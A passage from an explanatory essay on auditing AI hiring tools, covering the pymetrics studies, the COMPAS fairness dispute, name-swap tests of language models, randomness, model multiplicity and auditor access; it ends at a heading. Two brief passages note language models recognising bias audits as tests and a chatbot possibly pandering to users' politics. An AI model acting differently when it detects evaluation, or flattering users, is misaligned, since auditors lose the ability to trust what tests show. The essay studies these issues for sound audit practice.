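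Public accounts of the study misstate some of these figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, presents the 10.6% as a share of all the jobs in the data, but more than half of the 1,746 positions had too little information on race to test. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to an affected position, but that is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%.

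Grouping the positions by occupation still hid some adverse impact. In computer and mathematical jobs, the aggregate ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. Many positions with modest gaps seem to have diluted a smaller number with large ones. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains the masking a little differently in Smith's *Q&A* (2026). She describes a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and says this is roughly what they found. But such strong reversals must be rare, because only 4 of 877 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

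#### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some apparent bias by luck. At the usual 5% level, 772 perfectly fair positions would produce dozens of significant gaps. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from least to most likely to be luck and requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. It aims to keep false alarms to 5% of flagged positions on average, or about four of the 82 they flagged.

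Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The 54 that the correction removes may still have adverse impact. The researchers point out that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much in enforcement, because an agency could investigate a single employer and would then have only one test to consider. The corrected figure is safer for statements about pymetrics as a whole.

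The distribution of the flags is also hard to explain by chance. After the correction, 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, 47 against Asian applicants, 6 against Hispanic applicants and 4 against white applicants. The data include far more white applicants than Black applicants, so gaps against white applicants should have been easier to detect.

#### What the study leaves open

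About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low because they could not count these applicants or test positions where fewer than 30 people reported their race. That is plausible for the totals, but including the missing data could raise or lower the ratio for any one position, as it could in the New York audits. Some of the data is missing because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask about race. The company had told earlier auditors that more than 75% of players complete its demographic survey, which may be true of the people who see it.

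Nobody knows what causes the disparities. The models never receive an applicant's race or name, so they must come from differences in how people play the games and from which behaviour each model scores highly. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having applicants pop balloons, and she mentions a friend's remark that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line. She stresses that there is no causal evidence, and her co-author Dan Jurafsky says the same in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*.

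The study also does not show that any employer broke the law. The researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well, a question that matters in an American lawsuit. Only 16% of the applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave none, so American law would not apply to some of the positions. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

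### People rejected everywhere

Comparing groups can't reveal that several employers keep rejecting the same individuals. Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the overall average, those shares would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

The 4% figure has attracted the most attention, but it is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected all ten times. The 10% figure is more reliable because it is based on the nearly 36,000 people who applied to exactly four positions.

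pymetrics reuses an applicant's gameplay for any application within 330 days, and it used 42 of its models at more than one company. Someone who applies to two companies that use the same model therefore gets the same score twice, although they may reasonably think they have had two chances. This explains some repeated rejections, but most involve different models that weigh the same gameplay in similar ways.

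Bommasani and colleagues blame the shared vendor, citing an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, rejections by every employer were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. But the fictional CVs were designed to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and separate human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from the vendor and how much from the applicants. Bommasani and colleagues concede that they had no measure of applicant quality.

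Because the models return the same output for the same gameplay, pymetrics could test how past applicants would have fared if they had applied elsewhere. It ran a random sample of them through models that had not assessed them before, producing results for 939 people across 495 models. Even the least successful person would have received 52 recommendations.

But nobody applies to 495 jobs. The researchers therefore limited each person to models for which at least one other applicant had faced both that model and one the person had faced, which left an average of 145 models per person. A person choosing at random from these would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models decided independently.

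A vendor could have an impact ratio of 1 in every position and still reject the same people each time. These rejections are consistent, so they aren't noise, but a typical bias audit would not detect the pattern because it measures gaps between groups, and here there are none.

### Why the same vendor passed in 2021

pymetrics had already passed a much closer inspection of its software. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the 2021 paper on the audit that pymetrics funded, describe how a team from Northeastern University read the source code and examined the working files for seven finished models. pymetrics had chosen five of them at random from recent projects. For one model the auditors also received the full data, and they spent most of their time on that.

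The auditors wanted to know whether pymetrics tested every model against the four-fifths rule before a client used it, as it claimed. The company ran the test on a panel of people who had played its games and volunteered their race and sex, typically more than 10,000 of them. It balanced the panel so that each group had an equal share. A model had to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 at both the 50th and 70th percentile cut-offs.

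The auditors confirmed that the code calculated the ratio correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as an input. Acting as a malicious client, they then tried to get a biased model through by supplying manipulated employee data, but the checks caught it or the software corrected for it. They also found that a data scientist could upload a model without testing it. pymetrics guarded against this with a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

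The auditors also looked at missing game results, which pymetrics filled in with the median for all players. This could have distorted the test because some groups had more missing results than others. They tried other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still passed at any cut-off an employer was likely to use. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they had set out.

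The audit had important limits. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combined groups such as Black women. They did not check the models' results among real applicants, although pymetrics said it did this every year and replaced any model that failed. They warned that the panel might not resemble the people who apply for a given job.

| | 2021 audit | 2026 study |
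|---|---|---|
| Material | Source code, seven completed model files, full data for one model | Recommendations on 4.2 million real applications |
| People in the test | A balanced panel of past players | The actual applicants for each position who reported their race |
| What it could detect | Coding errors, direct use of race or sex, ways around the company's checks | Gaps in particular jobs, repeated rejection of the same people |
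| What it could not detect | Gaps that appear only among a job's real applicants | Why the gaps arose, or whether rejected applicants would have done well |

A model can pass a bias test on a panel and still show bias when used for a particular job. Suppose a model rewards fast play, and groups A and B play equally fast in the panel, so the model passes. If one job then attracts older applicants from group B than from group A, and older people play more slowly, the same model's impact ratio for that job can fall well below 0.8.

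Seven models were also a small sample. If 10.6% of positions have a problem, a random sample of seven will miss all of them about 46% of the time, so the auditors could easily have missed the problem even with the right data. If the company's yearly checks worked as described, some of the 82 positions may have used a faulty model for only part of the four years, though applicants during that time would still have lost out.

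### Why fairness measures conflict

The selection rate, the measure used so far, does not show whether the tool's judgments were correct. Once auditors know the outcomes, they can compare errors instead, but they must then choose which errors to compare, and more data cannot settle that choice. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score in *State v. Loomis*.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

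| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest who had received a higher risk score, was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of rearrested people whom the tool had scored as low risk, was much higher for white defendants. ProPublica considered these differences evidence of bias.

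Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, preferred the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with higher scores who were rearrested. PPV was about the same for both groups, so a higher score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest in either group. Northpointe considered this evidence of fairness, and both sides had calculated their figures correctly.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the two findings go together. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends, then

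FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a group of 1,000 people where half reoffend, a tool with a false negative rate of 40% correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. If its predictive value is 60%, those 300 make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the tool also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend. Its false positive rate must therefore be 40%.

In a second group of 1,000 people, the predictive value is still 0.6 and the false negative rate is still 0.4, but only 30% reoffend. The tool correctly flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 17%. The tool has the same predictive value and misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups, but a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

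The developer could equalize the false positive rates, but the groups would then differ on another measure. To lower the first group's rate to 17% without missing more reoffenders, the tool could wrongly flag only about 86 people instead of 200. Its predictive value for that group would rise to 78%, so a high score would mean something different for each group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Some critics said ProPublica had set its threshold for a high score too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a stricter threshold.

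The same arithmetic applies to hiring if "flagged" means "advanced to interview" and the base rate is the share of applicants who would do the job well. The tool in the example advances 500 of 1,000 people in the first group and 300 of 1,000 in the second. Its impact ratio is therefore 0.6, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But the tool treats the groups equally by two other reasonable measures, since it rejects 40% of the good candidates in each group, and 60% of those it advances in each group are good.

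Which measure should count depends partly on what happens to the people the tool misjudges. Chouldechova shows that unequal false positive rates do harm when a high score brings a harsher penalty. If a high score brings extra help instead, a false positive harms the person much less, and people wrongly scored as low risk have more reason to complain. She calls fairness a social and ethical concept, "not a statistical one". *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), a law review article, takes up the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's point that the COMPAS dispute forces a normative choice between kinds of fairness.

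An auditor can calculate all of these measures and publish them side by side, which would be more than most bias audits do. But the auditor can't tell from the results which measure should take priority. Unless a law or standard specifies one, the vendor or the auditor will choose.

### Whether the tool picks good candidates

Equal selection rates are no evidence of what psychologists call validity, a test's ability to predict who will do the job well. Neither of the pymetrics studies measured validity. Wilson and colleagues said that, as computer scientists, they were not qualified to judge whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. They saw a confidential presentation of pymetrics' own validation studies and encouraged the company to publish the results. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance.

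Validity matters for fairness because an employer can more easily justify a gap between groups if the tool identifies better employees. If the tool is close to useless, any gap it produces harms the disadvantaged group with almost no benefit to the employer.

An employer can't easily check validity from its ordinary records, because it knows how the people it hired performed but not how those the tool rejected would have performed. If everyone who got through does well, the tool may be excellent, or the rejected applicants might have done equally well. Bana advises letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage regardless of their score and tracking how they perform. The extra interviews cost money, but they give a few people a chance they would not have had, and I know of no cheaper way to find out whether the tool works.

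But then somebody has to judge how well the new employees perform, and that judgement may be biased. If managers rate women lower than men for the same work, a tool that predicts the ratings perfectly will prefer men, and its predictions will look accurate for both sexes. pymetrics faces a similar problem because its models learn from a client's existing staff. If past recruiters preferred a certain kind of person, the model may favour the same kind, regardless of what the job requires. A health care algorithm that chose patients for extra help similarly went wrong by using the cost of their past treatment to measure their need.

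In the COMPAS data, the outcome is a new arrest, which is not the same as a new crime. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups commit another offence. A score flags 60% of the reoffenders and 20% of the others in both groups, so it treats the groups alike by any measure. But the police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in group A and only 50% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
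| True predictive value | 67% | 67% |
| Predictive value measured by arrests | 50% | 33% |
| True false positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate measured by arrests | 26% | 30% |

An auditor who relies on arrest records will conclude that the score is too harsh on group B, because group B's offenders more often go uncaught. The obvious correction would be to lower group B's scores or raise group A's. Either change would leave group A worse off relative to group B because the police watch group A more closely.

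Data errors can also mislead an auditor, though they affect some measures more than others. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica assembled its records had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorts the predictive value. It barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not, and including too many reoffenders doesn't change the fraction of them that the tool had flagged. The error therefore doesn't undermine ProPublica's main finding.

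The impact ratio avoids all these problems because it needs no information about outcomes. That is a good reason to keep it, provided nobody mistakes it for evidence that the tool chooses well. To test that, an auditor has to check the outcomes against something that the same police or managers did not produce. For a hiring tool, this could be work samples that assessors mark without knowing who produced them.

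## Replicability, consistency and bias

The strongest argument for replicability is that an auditor can experiment on a system that always gives the same output for the same input. The auditor gives a hiring tool an application, changes only the applicant's sex, and runs the tool again. If the score changes, the applicant's sex affected it. An auditor can't run this test on a recruiter, who remembers the first application and can't reliably say how they would have judged a different one.

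*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) bases a legal argument on this difference. A court that sees a gap between groups has to work out what caused it. Recruiters may lie about their reasons, and often don't know them. An algorithm is also hard to understand, since nobody can tell from the code alone what it will do, but anyone with access can run it as often as they like.

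An auditor can also re-run the training. Suppose a police force's hiring tool recommends few women, and its developers trained it to predict how many arrests an officer will make. The auditor can retrain it on the same records to predict how well officers get on with residents, and see how much of the gap between men and women disappears. This tests the developers' choice of what to predict, which changing the name on an application can't do.

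None of this works unless the company keeps the training data, the training program and the finished model. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require it, and they warn that without such safeguards algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect.

### A paired test, step by step

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran such an experiment on eight language models. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview, which they transcribed. They removed the name, title, pronouns, college and other signs of race or sex from each application. They then made eight copies of each, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, and gave each copy a matching name and pronouns. The models rated every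 copy from 1 to 5.

The eight copies describe the same teacher with the same experience, so any consistent difference in their ratings must come from the details the researchers inserted. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. The researchers then varied the test with one model, GPT-3.5, and found the same pattern when they reworded the instructions, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

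The ratings of the real applicants could not have shown this. If an employer advanced only people GPT-3.5 rated 5, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and if a 3 was enough, the groups were nearly equal. These figures were imprecise, and real differences in qualifications might have explained them.

### What changing the name leaves out

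A proxy is a detail that stands in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Changing only the name on a CV leaves every proxy in place. Suppose a tool deducts ten points for a career break of a year or more. If an auditor takes the CV of Mary, who took such a break, and changes her name to Mark, the score stays the same and the test detects no bias. But if 30% of female applicants and 5% of male applicants have taken such a break, the tool deducts points from women at six times the rate of men.

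To catch this, the auditor has to change the break instead of the name and count how many real applicants of each sex have such a break. A CV contains many details that could act as proxies, and the auditor has to guess which ones to test.

Gaebler and colleagues also hid names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the model, but the gaps between the real groups changed little. A tool that isn't given names would still pass any name-swapping test perfectly. A simple statistical model could predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the censored files, so the tool may have been responding to proxies. Differences in qualifications could also explain the remaining gaps, and a name-swapping test can't distinguish between these explanations.

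### More accurate, more consistent and more biased

Consistency removes noise, and noise is a real problem for applicants. But a tool can be less noisy than the people it replaces and still treat a group worse. The mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, shows how. It is the average of the squared differences between the scores that people receive and the scores they deserve, and it has two parts:

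mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average.

Suppose a panel of recruiters underrates women by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Its mean squared error is 2² + 8² = 68. A deterministic model that underrates women by 5 points every time has a mean squared error of 5² + 0² = 25. The model is more accurate and more consistent than the panel, but also more biased.

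How this affects a particular woman depends on the pass mark. If it is 67, a woman who deserves 85 always passes with the model, whereas the panel would reject her about 2% of the time. A woman who deserves 70 has about a 55% chance of passing with the panel but no chance with the model, which gives her 65 every time. The only people the model wrongly rejects are women who deserve to pass by less than 5 points.

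Consistency does make a known bias easier to correct. If the employer adds 5 points to the model's scores for women, the error drops to zero, but adding 2 points to the panel's scores still leaves an error of 64. The model's bias is also easier to measure, because one run is enough. The panel would have to rate the same application about 64 times, without remembering its earlier ratings, before a 2-point bias stood out clearly from the random variation in its scores.

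But the auditor has to know what score the woman deserves, and employers rarely know it. In the United States, adding points by sex or race could also count as intentional discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an algorithm sometimes needs to know an applicant's race to correct for biased data, for example when teachers write weaker references for pupils of one race. They acknowledge that the law on this is unclear.

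An employer could also reduce noise without a model. If four independent panels rate each applicant and the employer averages their scores, the scatter falls from 8 to 4 and the error from 68 to 20, which is lower than the model's. Using four panels would be expensive. Averaging four runs of the deterministic model would not reduce its error, because every run gives the same score.

### Why language models give different answers

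Many newer hiring tools use language models, which are often not deterministic. A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to "yes" and 40% to "no" when an employer asks whether to interview someone. If the employer submits the same CV twice, the two answers will differ 48% of the time.

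Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely word, the same prompt sometimes produces different answers. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Providers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of the sums. The difference is tiny, but it can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word. Answers can also change because providers update their models, sometimes without changing the name.

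Researchers don't always allow for randomness in a model's answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of fictional applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or a typically white name. They set the temperature to zero and treated every answer as deterministic. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, point out that a temperature of zero does not guarantee deterministic answers. Two of the services Vohra and Ravikiran used also added randomness that they could not control.

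The main result of Gao and colleagues probably holds even if some answers varied at random. GPT-3.5, the oldest model they tested, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, and in 953 of these the yes went to the applicant with the white name. Random variation alone would have favoured each applicant about equally, although it could explain the difference in any one pair.

An auditor therefore needs to measure how much a tool's answers vary before looking for bias, most simply by submitting identical applications several times. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), a study of CV screening, included a small baseline of this kind. Without one, an auditor might submit a borderline CV to the 60% tool once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Even if the tool ignores names, there is a 24% chance that it accepts the man and rejects the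 woman. With 100 runs of each version, the measured gap would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. An auditor also learns little about other CVs by running just one, so the test needs many different CVs.

The auditor should use the employer's own settings, record the exact version of the model and the instructions, and repeat the test when any of these change. The audit should report a range instead of a single figure. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, estimated a gap of 0.2 percentage points between Black and white names in yes-or-no hiring decisions, with a range from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other. The range shows how large a gap the test might have missed, though the researchers acknowledge that their limits on undetected gaps leave out variation between runs.

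### Equally accurate models can differ in bias

Even a deterministic tool is only one of many its developer could have built. Training usually involves random choices that depend on a starting number called a seed, so a different seed produces a different model. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" when several models are equally accurate overall but give different results for some individuals.

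The disagreement can be large. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, simulated 1,000 job candidates whose true quality varied with a standard deviation of 1. Each employer's algorithm estimated that quality with its own random error (standard deviation 0.5). The algorithms were equally accurate, but if two of them each accepted the half of the candidates it rated higher, they would disagree about one candidate in five. Models that differ only in their seed would probably disagree less, because they learn from the same data.

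Multiplicity can also change measured bias. Suppose a developer trains a CV screener twice with different random seeds. Both versions advance 50 of 100 men and are equally accurate about them. Of 100 women who apply, 45 would do the job well.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates advanced | 33 | 31 |
| Weak candidates advanced | 8 | 6 |
| Good candidates rejected | 12 | 14 |
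| Women misjudged | 20 | 20 |
| Women's selection rate | 41% | 37% |
| Impact ratio | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The versions misjudge the same number of women, but only version 1 has an impact ratio above 0.8, so a rejected applicant could cite it as a less discriminatory alternative in an American lawsuit.

However, a vendor could keep retraining until one version passes on the auditor's data. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same danger in prediction contests, where teams that can see the test data may try a vast number of models until one happens to fit. A ratio of 0.82 obtained this way would partly reflect luck and might not hold for the next applicants. The auditor should therefore ask how many versions the vendor tried, and test the final one on applicants whose data the vendor did not use to choose it.

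The differences between models on the market can be much larger, though such models also differ in size and training. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released four months later, favoured them by 0.16 points, a gap that could be due to chance.

### Why audits of CV screening disagree

Audits of the same model can also produce different findings. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies that tested the same version of ChatGPT 3.5 on CV screening. One found extensive bias by race and sex, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

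Larger studies also reach different conclusions. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find the CVs closest to a job description. Their later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), reports significant discrimination, especially against Black men. Keita and colleagues asked five chat models to estimate applicants' salaries in the role of an ordinary or senior recruiter. Vohra and Ravikiran tested hiring, lending and medical triage.

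| Study | What the researchers changed | What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Names and pronouns on 801 real applications | Score each from 1 to 5 | Higher scores for women and minority candidates |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Names on CVs | Match CVs to jobs | Discrimination, especially against Black men |
| Gao and colleagues | Names on short fictional profiles | Answer yes or no | The 2023 model favoured white names; later ones favoured Black names or showed no clear gap |
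| Vohra and Ravikiran | Names on 12 fictional profiles per field | Rate, accept or reject, and rank | No reliable gap |
| Keita and colleagues | Names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions on 2,484 CVs | Estimate a salary | Higher estimates for men in all ten combinations of model and role |

The choice of model accounts for some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. They think that developers' efforts to make newer models behave acceptably first reversed the bias and then reduced it. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023.

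Gaebler and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, but found that it favoured women and minority candidates. They used a version from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. Gaebler and colleagues also supplied full applications and asked for a written summary before the score, whereas Gao and colleagues supplied short profiles and allowed a one-word answer. The summary is unlikely to explain the reversal, because Gaebler and colleagues found the same pattern without it. The model version, the applications or the type of answer could each explain it.

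Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the format of the question affects bias. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran gave the same profiles to five models in both formats. They found no such reversal, and no reliable gap in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups after correcting for the number of tests. Format therefore looks like a weak explanation for the earlier result, at least when models may give tied ranks, which the earlier study did not allow.

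The details that researchers change along with the name matter more. Keita and colleagues gave women's CVs phrases such as "people manager" and men's CVs phrases such as "technical lead", because women and men are often described this way. The models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. The researchers then repeated the test on 300 CVs with identical descriptions for both sexes. The name, title and pronouns alone raised men's estimates in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior role. Where this effect was clear, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. An audit that changed only the name would therefore have measured a smaller gap.

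Asking a model to estimate a salary may itself produce a different result from asking it whether to interview someone. Men earn more on average, and a model could reproduce that gap in its salary estimates while treating men and women equally when it selects people to interview.

Researchers can also hide a bias by the way they group or compare people. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of more than 360,000 CVs in which models scored Black men lower and Black women higher. The average difference for all Black applicants could have been near zero. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named CVs with nameless ones and finds that some models score named applicants lower while others score them higher. A comparison between named groups alone would miss a penalty that affected all of them equally.

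Some differences come from mistakes in the audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, one version seemed to produce a large bias against Black names, of 0.32 on their standardised scale. They noticed that the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96 out of 5, against 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording fell to 0.01. Candidates also gained about a tenth of a place in the rankings by appearing first, an advantage at least comparable to any effect of race or sex in that test.

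Models can also often recognise an audit. When asked about the purpose of requests that showed four copies of one application side by side under different names, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias. They always ranked the copies equally, but they did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models adjusted their rankings because they recognised a test. Either way, an auditor learns almost nothing from such a test. It is better to submit the copies separately, or to mix names among applications of different quality.

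Studies sometimes disagree less than their headlines suggest. Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B, as did Vohra and Ravikiran. The model slightly favoured Black names in both studies, but only the larger study had enough data to rule out chance.

Auditors can check their method by planting a bias of known size in the data and seeing whether it detects that bias. In a ranking of patients, Vohra and Ravikiran measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48. They measured a planted gap of 0.10 as 0.08, which they could not distinguish from zero.

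### When every employer makes the same mistake

The woman who deserves 70 and always gets 65 also illustrates a moral objection to consistency. If ten employers all use the model, every one of them will reject her. The chance of that would be far below 1% if each employer used its own panel and the panels' errors were independent.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that one employer's arbitrary rule does not in itself wrong the people it excludes, because employers don't owe applicants an efficient hiring process. The moral problem begins when the same rule governs a whole sector, since it can then shut people out of an important part of life, even if they belong to no protected group and the tool passes every fairness test. On this view, scattered errors are better than a consistent one, because someone misjudged by one employer can try another. Hedden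 and Raghavan explain that Creel would have individual firms add some randomness to their screening.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. Even with a shared ranking, rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, because once the first firm takes the top candidate, the next can take the runner-up. If separate panels lead to the woman who deserves 70 being hired, somebody else goes without a job.

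They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms. If the firms share an algorithm, it can rank the candidates in six ways, and any given candidate comes last and misses out in two of them. If the firms use separate algorithms, there are 36 possible combinations of rankings, and the candidate misses out in 12, so the risk is one in three either way.

This is a good answer to the claim that a shared algorithm leaves more people jobless, but a weaker one to the worry about bias, because the example treats every ranking as equally likely and so assumes away the bias an auditor is looking for. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm put some group at the bottom, a shared one would certainly exclude a group, while separate ones might not. They say that if no algorithm was that biased, separate algorithms could still exclude a whole group by accident, but a shared one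 could not. Most real biases lie between these extremes. A shared model that takes 5 points off every woman would make women more likely to be among the ten without jobs in every round of hiring.

Separate decisions may also be less independent than the ten panels in the example. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to underrate people with foreign accents, so an applicant may face the same prejudice at many firms. Software from different companies can share errors too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that tools built on the same model or training data tend to exclude the same people.

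With a shared algorithm, auditors have only one system to check, and one repair helps applicants everywhere. But any bias the auditors miss affects all those applicants too.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a shared algorithm may stop all employers from learning how well the candidates it underrates would have done. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate information chose better people overall than firms with one shared source of the same quality. A shared system that pooled all the firms' information did better still, but the researchers doubt anyone could build one in practice.

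This matters for bias because employers often have less information about groups they have rarely hired. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. In that study, an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates whose quality was uncertain selected a more diverse group than algorithms that ranked candidates only by estimated quality.

Creel's randomness could help employers learn in a similar way, and it doesn't have to prevent an audit. If an employer decides some borderline cases by random draw and records each draw, an auditor can still re-run every decision and get the same result.

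## What auditors are shown and who pays them

An auditor can re-run a company's hiring decisions only if the company hands over the model and its records, and outsiders rarely get either. In the usual arrangement described in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a company's own staff may see every technical detail, while outside researchers send inputs to the finished product and study the outputs. Companies are also disclosing less about their data and models as competition grows. The people who can examine a hiring tool most closely therefore often have the most to lose from a bad audit result.

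### What each level of access can reveal

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should get more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). The paper uses "outside-the-box access" for access to training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. An auditor with none of these can still use whatever the company has published.

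| What the auditor has | A bias the auditor can find | A bias the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | A stated rule that excludes a group, such as accepting only spoken answers, which shuts out some deaf applicants | A low selection rate that the company hasn't published |
| Queries to the system | A score that changes with the name on the CV | A penalty for some detail the auditor didn't think to vary |
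| The model's internals | A model that works out applicants' sex from other details and uses it in the score | A gap that comes from the employer's cut-off or from who applies |
| Training data, logs and design documents | Past ratings that marked women down, which the model learned to copy | A tendency to reject good candidates from one group, because nobody saw those people work |

Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. They give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can only collect examples in which it seems not to pander. An auditor with access to its activations can train a second model to predict the user's politics from them. If the second model fails, the chatbot probably doesn't encode the user's politics, and so can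 hardly adjust to them. An auditor could use the same method to test whether a CV screener encodes applicants' sex. Failing to find it would be reassuring, but finding it would be less conclusive, because a model can encode a detail without using it in the score.

Most of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite for white-box access concerns deliberate attacks and dangerous capabilities, where the auditor is looking for a rare failure. A gap between the average results of two groups is easier to find without that access than a rare failure is. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for a useful audit. Queries work on any kind of model and show what the system does, regardless of its documentation. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

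What an auditor can detect also depends on what each query returns. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes auditors who see only decisions from those who also see scores. Suppose two men score 40 and 80, two women score 55 and 65, and the pass mark is 60. One man and one woman pass, and both groups average 60. If an employer raises the pass mark to 70, no woman passes. An auditor could have predicted this from the individual scores, but not from the decisions or the average scores.

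### More access or more tests

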